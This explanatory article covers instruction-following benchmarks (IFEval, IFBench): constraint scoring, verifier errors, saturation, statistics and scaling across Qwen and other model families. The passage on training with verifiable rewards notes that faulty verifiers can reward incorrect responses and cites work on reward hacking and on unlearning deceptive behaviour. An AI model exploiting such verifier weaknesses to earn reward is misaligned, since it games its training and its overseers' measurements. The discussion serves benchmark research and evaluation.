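# How compliance with checkable instructions changes with model size and training

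## What is a verifiable constraint, and how is compliance scored?

Instruction following is the ability of a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to do what a person asks in ordinary language. Developers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts (the texts a model receives) with a fixed way of scoring the responses. Some benchmarks focus on conditions that a short program can check, such as a word limit, a required keyword or an output format. The best known is IFEval, short for Instruction-Following Eval, which researchers at Google and Yale University released in November 2023. Scores have risen a great deal since then, while models grew larger and developers changed how they train them. It is not obvious how much of the rise is due to size and how much to training, and the answer depends in part on what the scores count.

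### The request and its constraints

Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, the benchmark's entry in a UK government collection of model tests, reproduces one of the prompts. It asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, that is at least 300 words long, contains no commas, and has at least three highlighted sections. Writing the summary is the request, the task the user wants done. The three conditions are verifiable constraints, meaning a short program can check whether the output meets them. IFEval scores only the constraints, so a summary of a different person's life would get full marks if it met all three.

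Testing only verifiable constraints drastically narrows the range of instructions evaluated. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced IFEval, defends this choice on practical grounds. Readers can disagree about whether a text has a funny tone. Human grading is slow and expensive, and a second team cannot easily reproduce the results. Using a language model as the grader is less expensive, but the score then depends on how well that model grades. A program that counts words gives the same result every time it checks the same text.

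Later comparisons mostly support this. *Verifiable Format Control for Large Language Model Generations* (2025) compared Python checks with a model's judgement of the same formats. The checks ran about 100 times faster, and even GPT-4o, then an advanced OpenAI model, gave inconsistent verdicts. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a hard-coded program with a model judge on 120 tasks in which a model operates computer software. The program agreed with human graders on 113 tasks, and the model judge agreed with them on 95. These tasks are very different from word limits, though, and part of the gap arose because the judge had to work from screenshots while the program could inspect the application's state directly.

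A program can check only what appears in the text. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of "read each file individually", an instruction about process. A model that ignores it may produce the same response as one that follows it. Programs also cannot judge quality. *LIFT* (2026), a more recent benchmark, therefore uses code to check some constraints, such as whether a text uses the word "cards" three to six times, and a language model to judge those that simple code cannot.

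### How Zhou and colleagues built IFEval

The benchmark has 25 types of constraint in nine groups.

| Group | Number of types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | use a given word N times |
| Language | 1 | write the entire response in a given language |
| Length | 4 | answer with at least N sentences |
| Detectable content | 2 | add a postscript |
| Detectable format | 6 | give the entire output as JSON, a standard data format |
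| Combination | 2 | repeat the request word for word, then answer |
| Letter case | 3 | use capital letters only |
| Start and end | 2 | finish with an exact phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | use no commas |

Zhou and colleagues chose these types because they were either easy to verify or common in real applications, so the list includes some that few users would ever want. Each type comes in many versions, which differ in their phrasing and their numbers (450 to 500 words in one prompt, 350 to 400 in another). The list is easy to extend, and later benchmarks such as IFBench have added to it.

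Zhou and colleagues made their prompts in four steps. First, they attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to each of a set of base prompts, such as "write an essay". Some combinations conflict, as when one constraint demands five paragraphs and another fewer than 20 words. They therefore used few-shot prompting, which means showing a language model a few worked examples of a task, to find the illogical prompts, and removed them. They then used few-shot prompting again to rephrase the remaining prompts, because if every prompt had the same wording, a good score might reflect familiarity with that wording. Finally, they read and edited the results one by one.

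The resulting test has 541 prompts. Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025), who adapted it to French, Japanese and Spanish in *M-IFEval*, counted 305 of the original prompts with one constraint, 179 with two and 57 with three, or 834 constraints in all. Some types of constraint appear much more often than others, and so weigh much more heavily in a model's score. For example, the ban on commas appears in 66 prompts, and the instruction to choose one of several listed answers in only 10.

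### What a verifier does

A verifier is the program that decides whether a response satisfies one constraint. Zhou and colleagues write it as a function, is_followed(response, constraint), which returns true or false. It gives no partial credit, so a 299-word response fails a 300-word minimum just as a three-word response does.

The score depends on the verifier's definition of the constraint, which can differ from what a reader would take the words to mean. Google Research's *instructions test*, a file of small trials for the verifiers, includes two examples. One gives the sentence counter strings of the letter x separated by full stops, exclamation marks and question marks. The counter finds four sentences, so the text passes a minimum of four and fails a minimum of five. The other tests the constraint to answer with one of several options. The response passes even though, after opening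 with the permitted option "My answer is no", it rambles about being a chatbot that is still under development.

### Four scores from one set of verdicts

Two metrics summarize the verdicts. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts whose constraints are all satisfied. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints satisfied across all prompts. For IFEval, prompt-level accuracy is calculated over 541 prompts and instruction-level accuracy over 834 constraints.

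There are also two ways to reach each verdict. Strict scoring applies the verifier to the response as the model wrote it. This produces false negatives, in which the verifier fails a response that any reasonable person would accept. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model may bold that sentence using Markdown, the plain-text notation that chatbots use for formatting, which puts two asterisks on either side of it. The email then ends in asterisks, so a naive string comparison finds no match.

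Loose scoring is their remedy. It uses three cleaning operations:

- removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic type
- removing the first line, which is often an opener like "Sure, here it is:"
- removing the last line, which is often a closer like "Hope it helps."

Applying or skipping each of the three operations gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the response, including the unchanged original. A constraint counts as satisfied if any version passes, so a loose score can never be lower than the strict one.

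Loose scoring, however, creates false positives, where a response passes although it breaks the constraint. For example, a response that exceeds its word limit by ten words passes if its first line is twelve words long, because it is short enough without that line. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

The scoring code from Google Research makes loose scoring more generous than it may sound, because it checks the eight versions of the response separately for each constraint. Two constraints in one prompt can therefore pass on different versions, even if no single version satisfies both.

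### One response scored by hand

An invented case shows how far the four scores can drift apart. The request is a notice about a lost cat. The constraints are a title in double angular brackets, fewer than 20 words in total, and the exact ending "Please call me any time." A model produces these three lines:

```
<<Lost Grey Cat>>
Our grey cat slipped out on Monday night and has not come home.
**Please call me any time.**
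```

The lines have 3, 13 and 5 words, 21 together. The eight versions fare as follows.

| Version | Title | Fewer than 20 words | Exact ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | pass | fail (21) | fail |
| No asterisks | pass | fail (21) | pass |
| No first line | fail | pass (18) | fail |
| No last line | pass | pass (16) | fail |
| No asterisks, no first line | fail | pass (18) | pass |
| No asterisks, no last line | pass | pass (16) | fail |
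| No first line, no last line | fail | pass (13) | fail |
| All three removed | fail | pass (13) | fail |

Strict scoring uses only the top row, where one of the three constraints passes, so the instruction-level strict score is 33.3% and the prompt-level strict score is 0%. Loose scoring passes a constraint if its column contains at least one pass. Every column does, so both loose scores are 100%, even though no single row passes all three constraints. Loose scoring corrects a false negative on the ending, which failed the strict check only because of the harmless bold type. But it wrongly passes the length constraint, since the notice is too long.

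### The first results

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 S, the small version of PaLM 2. They collected the PaLM responses in August 2023 and the GPT-4 responses in November.

| Model | Prompt-level strict | Instruction-level strict | Prompt-level loose | Instruction-level loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1% | 55.8% | 47.0% | 59.1% |

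Later models score far higher than these two. The figures are also weak evidence about the effect of size. Zhou and colleagues warn that the two models are not directly comparable because they differ so much in their number of parameters, the adjustable values whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. The models also came from different companies and were trained differently, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of size from that of training.

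A model passes a prompt only if it satisfies every constraint in it, which may explain most of the gap between prompt-level and instruction-level scores. If a model satisfies each constraint with the same probability q, independently of the others, it passes a prompt with one constraint with probability q, a prompt with two with probability q², and a prompt with three with probability q³. Using GPT-4's instruction-level strict score as q, IFEval's mix of prompts would give a prompt-level score of 76.4%, close to the 76.9% that Zhou and colleagues observed. For PaLM 2 S, the same calculation gives 43.5%, and the observed score was 43.1%. The close match suggests that a special difficulty with combining two or three constraints isn't needed to explain most of the gap on this benchmark, though it doesn't prove that failures are independent, since constraint types differ in difficulty.

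### Why a bare "IFEval score" means little

The four scores for PaLM 2 S span 16 percentage points, so reported IFEval scores of 59 and 43 may describe the same model.

Developers differ in which score they report. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which describes a family of openly available models, gives the average of all four scores (prompt-level and instruction-level, each under strict and loose scoring). Inspect Evals computes the same average as its final result, as does *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 models. One InternLM2 model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 48.5 on this average, below PaLM 2 S at 51.2. The InternLM2 model would seem to be the better one if its average were compared with the 43.1% that Zhou and colleagues reported for PaLM 2 S under prompt-level strict scoring.

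Even the order of models within a single study can depend on the metric. Dussolle and colleagues ran eight models on the English prompts. GPT-4o led under strict scoring with 88.6, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet at 88.1, but under loose scoring Sonnet led with 93.0 and GPT-4o came third with 91.2. Evidently, bold type or opening and closing remarks lowered Sonnet's strict score more than GPT-4o's, or false positives raised its loose score more. The totals don't show which.

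The apparent benefit of size also depends on whether scoring is strict or loose. *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024) lists both scores for Meta's Llama 3.1 in three sizes. Going from 70 to 405 billion parameters raises the strict score from 83.1 to 85.6 and the loose score from 87.9 to 88.0. From the loose scores alone, a reader would conclude that nearly six times as many parameters made almost no difference.

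Test conditions also vary between reports that name the same metric. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, counts a response as compliant only if it is also coherent and in the appropriate language, which plain IFEval does not require. *SP^2DPO* (2026) puts a message before each prompt telling the model to follow every constraint exactly. It is uncertain whether this helps. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tried several opening messages on a harder derivative of IFEval. They found that encouraging the model to follow instructions did not raise scores, and that some messages giving it a persona lowered them by up to 8.2%.

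### Where verifiers go wrong

The false negatives and false positives so far come from formatting and loose scoring, but other errors come from the test items themselves. Dong and colleagues reviewed IFEval's prompts by hand, drew on complaints from other users, and found a small number of flawed ones. One requires the character "#" at least four times, but the verifier could count only the letters a to z. Another requires the letter "o" at least six times, but the verifier is set to check for fewer than six, so it fails responses that follow the instruction and passes those that don't. A third requires exactly six asterisks but displays seven. A fourth requires the model to repeat a sentence containing commas word for word and also to use no commas, so no response can satisfy both instructions.

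Each impossible prompt lowers every model's prompt-level accuracy by about 0.2 points. This hardly matters for a model that fails 200 prompts, but it accounts for a much larger share of the failures once the leading models fail only about twenty.

Two audits of later benchmarks suggest that simple verifiers are very accurate and that errors are concentrated in particular kinds of checks. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) compared 19 verifiers with labels from people who had not seen the verifiers' results. After one bug fix, 18 of the verifiers matched the human labels on every response. The other checked whether a response named at least two sources, which is less precisely defined than a word count, and it wrongly failed 3 of 15 responses. Each verifier was tested on only 15 to 31 responses, so the audit could easily have missed rarer errors.

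*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found scoring errors that arise when constraints are combined. In one case, a model had to write a certain number of sentences and include some computer code. It wrote five sentences and a block of code, but the verifier counted eight sentences because it splits text at every full stop, including those inside the code. In another case, a model numbered its list in words to satisfy a second constraint, but the verifier recognised only digits. Each verifier works well enough alone, but tests with many constraints per prompt are more likely to count a verifier's error as the model's failure.

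### Verifiers as a source of training

A program that grades responses can also help train the model that writes them. Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. All later training is called post-training, and the research on constraints relies mainly on three post-training methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. To teach word limits this way, developers collect prompts with word limits and responses that respect them.

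Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own responses and a program checks them to determine the reward. Training then makes the kinds of responses that earned a reward more likely.

A verifier's errors matter more in RLVR than in a benchmark. A false positive in a benchmark slightly raises a model's score, but in training it rewards the wrong behaviour, and the model can learn to produce more of it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) estimated how often faulty verifiers can accept incorrect responses by fuzzing them, which means automatically generating many test cases to expose faults in a program. A buggy verifier for mathematics accepted 83% of incorrect responses, because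 it passed any response in which the right number appeared before the final answer. A buggy verifier for JSON commands to other software accepted 87%, and one for computer code accepted 56%. Stricter versions of the three accepted none of the same incorrect responses. Because the test cases were designed to find weak spots, the percentages are a poor guide to how often a model would find one by chance. But a model makes many attempts during training, and the reward reinforces any incorrect responses that the verifier accepts.

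## How quickly did the scores reach their ceiling?

In November 2023 GPT-4 failed 125 of IFEval's 541 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, failed about 22. By then researchers had published IFBench, a harder successor with 58 new types of constraint. Less than a year later, a company that ranks AI models dropped IFBench from its main index because the leading models' scores had become too close together.

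### IFEval from 2023 to 2026

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* and described IFEval as quickly saturated. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announced a Chinese open-weight model in February 2026 and compared it with five other leading models.

| Date | Highest score in the source | Other scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4, 76.9% | PaLM 2 S, 43.1% | Zhou and colleagues |
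| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, 85.6% | Llama 3.1 70B, 83.1% | *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* |
| 2025 | GPT-4o, 88.6% | Claude Sonnet, 88.1% | Dussolle and colleagues |
| July 2025 | not given | models as small as 2 billion parameters, above 80% | Pyatkin and colleagues |
| December 2025 | GPT-5, 95.9% | median of 26 open models, about 86% | Dong and colleagues |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2, 94.8% | five other leading models, 90.9% to 93.9% | Alibaba Cloud |

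The rows come from different testers, so small differences between them mean little. For example, GPT-5.2 did not necessarily do worse than GPT-5. Dong and colleagues corrected the flawed prompts they found before testing GPT-5, and Alibaba Cloud does not specify which of the four IFEval scores it used. The overall rise is too large for such differences to explain, and it also appears within a single study. Dong and colleagues tested the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same corrected prompts, and it scored 61.6%, 34 points lower than GPT-5.

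Typical models improved about as much as the best ones. By mid-2025, some models with 2 billion parameters scored higher than the 2023 version of GPT-4, which was presumably far larger, though OpenAI has not published its size. Adding parameters therefore cannot be the only way to reach such a score.

### IFBench's first year

IFBench has the same basic design as IFEval but uses constraint types that its makers expected to be unfamiliar to existing models. When it appeared in July 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues had trained small models specifically to satisfy constraints, and the best of these reached about 54%. They reported that their models beat most leading ones but named OpenAI's o3 as an exception, which suggests that o3 did at least as well.

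In February 2026, the six models in Alibaba Cloud's comparison scored between 58.0% and 76.5%. In November 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 had the highest score, 83.3%, on *IFBench Benchmark*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models. An earlier Grok model and MiniMax-M3 both scored 82.9%.

Artificial Analysis added IFBench to its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks, in August 2025. On June 16, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it "due to saturation", saying it no longer distinguished frontier models well enough. The announcement included results for Grok 4.3 and MiniMax-M3, so these models were at least five months old when they led in November. The company also promised to keep running IFBench on new releases. If it has, no model released since June has beaten 83.3%, although AI models improved a great deal on other tests over the same months.

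### Who still uses the two tests?

IFEval has lost much of its role in ranking the best models, but Alibaba Cloud still listed it beside IFBench in February 2026. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that several technical reports on frontier models measure instruction following by IFBench compliance alone.

IFEval is also used to check for side effects. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes attempts to train deceptive habits out of models, and uses IFEval's 541 prompts to help measure how the models respond to instructions. A benchmark that cannot rank the best models can still show that a change has damaged a model, since a fall from 94% to 80% would be easy to see.

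Similarly, the version of the Intelligence Index current in November 2026 does not include IFBench, which Artificial Analysis lists as a standalone evaluation. Many of the index's nine evaluations give a model long tasks in software, science or office work.

### Which gaps between the leaders are real?

"Saturated" has a looser and a stricter meaning. Pyatkin and colleagues called IFEval saturated because many models, including small ones, scored above 80%, but a test can easily distinguish a model at 80% from one at 95%. Artificial Analysis used the word for a test that no longer separates the leading models, which can be checked using sampling error.

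A benchmark's prompts are a sample of all the prompts that someone could have written in the same style. Another sample would give a slightly different score. If a model passes a share p of n prompts, the standard error of its score, roughly the typical size of this chance variation, is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error is 1.0 percentage point for a score of 94% on IFEval's 541 prompts and 2.2 points for a score of 83% on IFBench's 300 prompts. The IFBench score is less precise because the benchmark has fewer prompts and because a score of 83% varies more from sample to sample than a score of 94%.

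The table applies the formula to the six models that Alibaba Cloud compared. It treats the IFEval figures as prompt-level scores.

| Model | IFEval | Standard error | IFBench | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8 | 1.0 | 75.4 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 1.0 | 70.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 1.1 | 70.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 93.4 | 1.1 | 70.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 92.6 | 1.1 | 76.5 | 2.4 |
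| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.9 | 1.2 | 58.0 | 2.8 |

If the errors in two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is larger than either one. By the usual convention, a gap counts as real if it is at least about twice its standard error. Two models scoring near 94% on IFEval must therefore differ by about 2.8 points, or 15 prompts, and two scoring near 83% on IFBench must differ by about 6 points.

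Of the 15 pairs among the six models, only one has a statistically significant gap on IFEval, the 3.9 points between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Even that gap is doubtful, because 15 comparisons of equally good models would produce 0.75 such gaps on average by chance. On IFBench, the gaps between Claude Opus 4.5 and each of the other five models are significant, but the differences among those five, up to 6.3 points, could be chance. So in February 2026 IFEval was saturated in the strict sense, while IFBench scores still showed Claude Opus 4.5 well behind the others.

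By November the top three models on IFBench were 0.4 points apart, or about one prompt. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 294 prompts five times, which makes the scores somewhat more precise than the formula suggests. The gain depends on how consistent a model's results are from run to run. If it always passes some prompts and always fails the rest, repetition adds no precision, and the standard error stays at 2.2 points. If it has the same 83% chance of passing every prompt, the 1,470 attempts are effectively independent, and the standard error falls to 1.0. The real figure is somewhere between the two. Even with a standard error of 1.0, a gap of 0.4 points is far too small to rank the three models.

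Every model answers the same prompts, so results for each prompt would allow a sharper comparison than totals do. GPT-5.2's IFEval score corresponds to 28 failed prompts and Claude Opus 4.5's to 49. If Claude Opus 4.5 failed all 28 prompts that GPT-5.2 failed, the standard error of the gap would be 0.8 points, and GPT-5.2's lead would be clear. If they failed none of the same prompts, the standard error would be 1.6 points, and the lead would be much less certain.

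Scores that count individual constraints need more care. Failures may cluster in the same prompts, and treating IFEval's 834 constraints as independent trials would then understate the error. Inspect Evals deals with this by rewriting its averaged final score. It gives each constraint the value

½(s_{p,i} + (n̄ / n_p) · s_p),

where s_{p,i} is the score of constraint i in prompt p, s_p is the score of the whole prompt, n_p is the number of constraints in that prompt, and n̄ is the average number per prompt. The mean of these values over all constraints equals the final score. The standard error can then be computed by grouping the values by prompt, so that a prompt with three constraints does not pass for three separate pieces of evidence.

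### What keeps the scores below 100%?

Sampling error explains why the top models are hard to tell apart, but not why their scores level off where they do. Faulty test items are an obvious possible cause.

Known faults in IFEval explain few of the remaining failures. The four flawed prompts described earlier could lower the maximum score by at most 0.7 points. Dong and colleagues also built an automatic check for invalid prompts, in which a language model reads each prompt along with the verifiers' code. Many of the original prompts it flagged were flawed or ambiguous. GPT-5 still failed about 22 prompts after the corrections, so the faults already found cannot explain those failures, though some of these prompts may contain faults that nobody has noticed.

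Genuine unreliability better explains at least part of the remainder. For each of the 541 prompts, Dong and colleagues used a language model to help write nine close variants. Three rephrased the prompt, three added a harmless extra constraint, and three changed a number or the task. A model got credit only if it passed the original and all nine variants. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to 78.4%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 61.6% to 27.9%. Some fall is inevitable when ten responses must all pass. If GPT-5 had passed each one independently with probability 0.959, it would have scored only 66%, so its failures were concentrated in certain groups of prompts. But it clearly had not mastered the 25 constraint types, even though a score near the ceiling might suggest that it had.

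The stricter test also separated the top models again. The five best proprietary models had scored within 2.6 points of each other on the corrected IFEval prompts, but they ranged from about 71% to 78% on the variants. In a smaller experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with word limits and varied the limits in steps of ten words. With Qwen3-8B, even changing the limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail. A model's IFEval score therefore depends partly on the particular numbers Zhou and colleagues chose.

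Other failures may come from a conflict between the request and the constraint. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces an IFEval prompt that asks for a story with some conversation in it and tells the model to use the letter "i" no more than twice. Any ordinary story fails, but a one-letter response passes because the verifier only counts letters. A model that fails this prompt may be unable to write under such a restriction, or it may have prioritized the story over the restriction.

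Such conflicts are probably more common in IFBench. It combines constraints with real users' requests, and although people checked that each pair was compatible, some pairs are still strange. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench*, which shows results prompt by prompt, includes a multiple-choice question about night-time air chemistry in the countryside that also requires ten single-word palindromes. The one model shown there, which passed 28.1% of the benchmark, wrongly gave "A Toyota, a Taco" as one of its palindromes. Another prompt requires a proof about metric spaces with two statements for every question. A stronger model could meet both constraints, but only by making the answers worse by most readers' standards.

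Verifier errors are harder to estimate. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical model of test items to find suspicious ones across a range of benchmarks, then inspected them by hand. The most common source of wrong labels was how a benchmark was built or checked, including by format verifiers. In many cases the response marked as correct satisfied a surface constraint, while the rejected one was closer to the intent of the prompt. These errors concern which of two responses is better, so they do not give an error rate for IFBench's pass-or-fail scores. They do suggest that verifier-based labels should be audited before the last few points are treated as a measure of skill.

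The test set-up can also lower scores. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors* limits responses to 3,072 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), and a model that is still writing out its reasoning at that point fails the prompt, whatever it would have answered. The paper also notes that the language detector and some default settings in IFEval's official code draw random numbers, so identical responses can score differently from one run to the next unless the tester fixes the starting point of the random sequence.

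It is uncertain how many of the best model's roughly 49 remaining failures on IFBench each of these causes explains. Comparing which prompts the leading models fail would help settle this. If nearly all of them fail the same prompts, those prompts are either faulty or extremely hard, and reading them should show which. If each model fails different prompts, the models are unreliable and the test itself is not yet limiting their scores. The five months without a new record fit the first possibility somewhat better, but developers may also have stopped trying to raise the score.

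### Why speed does not reveal the cause

Failure rates are a better measure of speed than points gained per month, because a model at 95% has only five points left to gain. On IFEval, the best model's failure rate fell from 23.1% with GPT-4 in November 2023 to 4.1% with GPT-5 in August 2025, halving about every eight months. On IFBench, it fell from at most about 46% with o3 in July 2025 to 16.7% with a model available by June 2026. That is also a halving roughly every eight months, or slower if o3 scored well above 54%. The scoring differs, since Artificial Analysis uses prompt-level loose accuracy and the GPT-4 figure is strict, but there is no sign here that failure rates fell faster on IFBench. IFBench saturated sooner mainly because the leading models bunched together at a lower score.

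A general improvement in models could produce this pattern, and so could training aimed at the kinds of constraint in the benchmarks. Pyatkin and colleagues gave a model with 8 billion parameters additional training that included IFEval's own constraint types, and its IFEval score rose from 82.4 to 92.2 without any increase in its size. Their training runs took about a day on average, while the best models took more than a year to gain that much, counting from Llama 3.1 405B at 85.6%. On a chart of scores by release date, the smaller model's jump would look the same as one that came from a larger or generally more capable model.

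IFBench's unfamiliar constraints gave some protection against this at first. The protection weakened when its makers released the verifiers and 29 more constraint types meant for training. From August 2025 developers also had a commercial reason to care about the score, because it counted towards a widely read ranking. That does not prove that anyone trained for the test. Alibaba Cloud attributes Qwen3.5's gains to reinforcement learning on a very wide range of tasks, and says that it did not optimize for specific metrics. But such training may well include output constraints, so even if this account is accurate, it does not separate the two explanations.

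Comparing models released at about the same time is more informative than the speed of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score of the six models in Alibaba Cloud's comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and by far the lowest on IFBench. MiniMax-M3 was within half a point of the top score on IFBench, but in June 2026 it scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where the leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. If general capability determined compliance with constraints, such mismatches should be rare. Differences in training are a likely reason for them, though a model that puts the request ahead of an awkward constraint would also score low on IFBench relative to its general ability.

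## How much does compliance depend on model size, and for which constraints?

Comparing models of different sizes from one family helps isolate the effect of size, because one developer trained them all at about the same time and in similar ways. The fullest record comes from Alibaba's Qwen models. In the 2024 Qwen families, larger models satisfied far more of IFEval's constraints than smaller ones. In the 2026 family, a model with 4 billion parameters comes within three points of one with 397 billion on IFEval, but trails it by 17 points on IFBench.

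### The families of 2024

*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives prompt-level strict IFEval scores for seven sizes of Qwen2.5, as well as scores for the older Qwen2, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Size | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.6 | 27.9 | | |
| 1.5B to 2B | 29.0 | 42.5 | 51.0 | |
| 3B | | 58.2 | | |
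| 7B to 9B | 54.7 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 75.9 |
| 14B | | 81.0 | | |
| 27B to 32B | | 79.5 | 77.1 | |
| 70B to 72B | 77.6 | 84.1 | | 83.6 |
| 405B | | | | 86.0 |

Larger models almost always score higher, but with diminishing returns. Qwen2.5's score rose 43 points from 0.5B to 7B and 13 points from 7B to 72B. The two ranges differ less in the share of failures removed, which was about 55% per tenfold increase in size in the first range and 44% in the second. Llama 3.1's improvement slowed more sharply, from 34% of failures removed per tenfold increase between 8B and 70B to 19% between 70B and 405B.

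The 14B model's lead over the 32B model is probably chance, because the gap of 1.5 points is smaller than its standard error of 2.4. Qwen's researchers also ran the family on a private English test of instruction following, where scores rose with every increase in size, from 33.4 at 0.5B to 82.7 at 72B. On a private Chinese test, the same models scored only 6.1 to 37.2, and scores were still rising at 72B. The levelling-off on IFEval therefore depends on how hard the test is.

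### Qwen3.5 in 2026

Some models in the newest family have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides many of the parameters into blocks and uses only a few blocks for each token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token, so its "size" could mean either number. A rough rule of thumb treats a mixture-of-experts model as equivalent to a dense model whose size is the geometric mean of the two counts, √(total × active).

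The scores below come from Qwen's pages for the 4B and 27B models and Alibaba Cloud's announcement of the 397B model.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Rough dense equivalent | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 4B | 89.8 | 59.2 |
| 9B | 9B | 9B | 91.5 | 64.5 |
| 35B | 3B | 10B | 91.9 | 70.2 |
| 27B | 27B | 27B | 95.0 | 76.5 |
| 122B | 10B | 35B | 93.4 | 76.1 |
| 397B | 17B | 82B | 92.6 | 76.5 |

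IFEval scores are nearly flat across model sizes, but the 27B model failed half as many prompts as the 4B model. If these are prompt-level scores, the 5.2-point gap is more than three times its standard error. The 397B model's lower score could be due to chance.

On IFBench, size clearly matters up to 27B, but the plateau after that is harder to interpret. The 397B model scores no better than the 27B model despite having 15 times as many total parameters, but it also has fewer active parameters. Measured by the geometric mean of total and active parameters, it is three times as large, and scores rise steadily up to 27B before levelling off. The plateau may therefore cover a much narrower range of effective sizes than the total parameter counts. Higher scores are possible, since Grok 4.3 later reached 83.3%.

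OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models also differ more on IFBench than on IFEval. In Qwen's comparison, the 120B version beat the 20B version by 0.7 points on IFEval (88.9 against 88.2) and by 3.9 on IFBench (69.0 against 65.1). With 300 prompts, the IFBench gap could also be due to chance.

### Smaller models caught up with older, larger ones

Returns to size shrank within each family, but each new generation needed fewer parameters to reach a given score. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured Qwen2.5 at 72.6% for the 7B model, 79.5% for 32B and 84.1% for 72B. Qwen3-8B scored 83.2%, almost as much as the older 72B model. Qwen's own *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) provide a more extreme pair. All scores are prompt-level strict.

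| Older model | Score | Newer model | Score | Reduction in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B | 55.8 | Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5 | 120 times |
| Qwen2-72B | 77.6 | Qwen2.5-14B | 81.0 | 5 times |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.1 | Qwen3-8B | 83.2 | 9 times |

In the same documents, Qwen1.5-110B scored 57.5, only 1.7 points higher than Qwen1.5-72B, despite having about 50% more parameters. Qwen2-72B scored 21.8 points higher than Qwen1.5-72B with no increase in size.

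Qwen3-8B's ability to write out its reasoning before answering does not explain why it nearly matches Qwen2.5-72B, which was not trained to do this. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers Qwen's models for images and text, lists Qwen3-8B at 83.0 without reasoning and 85.0 with it.

Qwen3.5-4B also outscored the previous generation's Qwen3-235B-A22B on IFBench, 59.2 to 51.7. The gap is slightly less than twice its standard error, so the smaller model may not actually be better, but the larger one showed no advantage despite having almost 60 times as many parameters.

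### What else differs between the sizes?

Models in the same family differ in more than their number of parameters. Developers often train the small ones by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Both *Qwen3 Technical Report* and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* credit this method for the strength of their small models. So although Qwen3-0.6B satisfies more than half of IFEval's prompts, this does not show that a 0.6B model could have learned to do so without a larger model to learn from.

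Post-training can also differ between models that share a name. Qwen updated Qwen3-4B in July 2025, and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists scores for both versions. With reasoning on, the model's IFEval score rose from 81.9 to 87.4, above the original Qwen3-8B's 85.0. A chart combining the updated 4B model with the original 8B model would make compliance appear to fall with size.

Comparisons between generations are also uncertain because the Qwen3.5 pages do not name their IFEval metric. Guo and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-72B at 84.1% at the prompt level and 89.3% at the instruction level. Qwen3.5-4B's score of 89.8 therefore roughly matches the older 72B model if it is an instruction-level score, but is well ahead if it is a prompt-level score. Even for the same model, results can differ by a point or two between tests. Qwen reports 71.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, while Guo and colleagues measured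 72.6.

### Training on the test task

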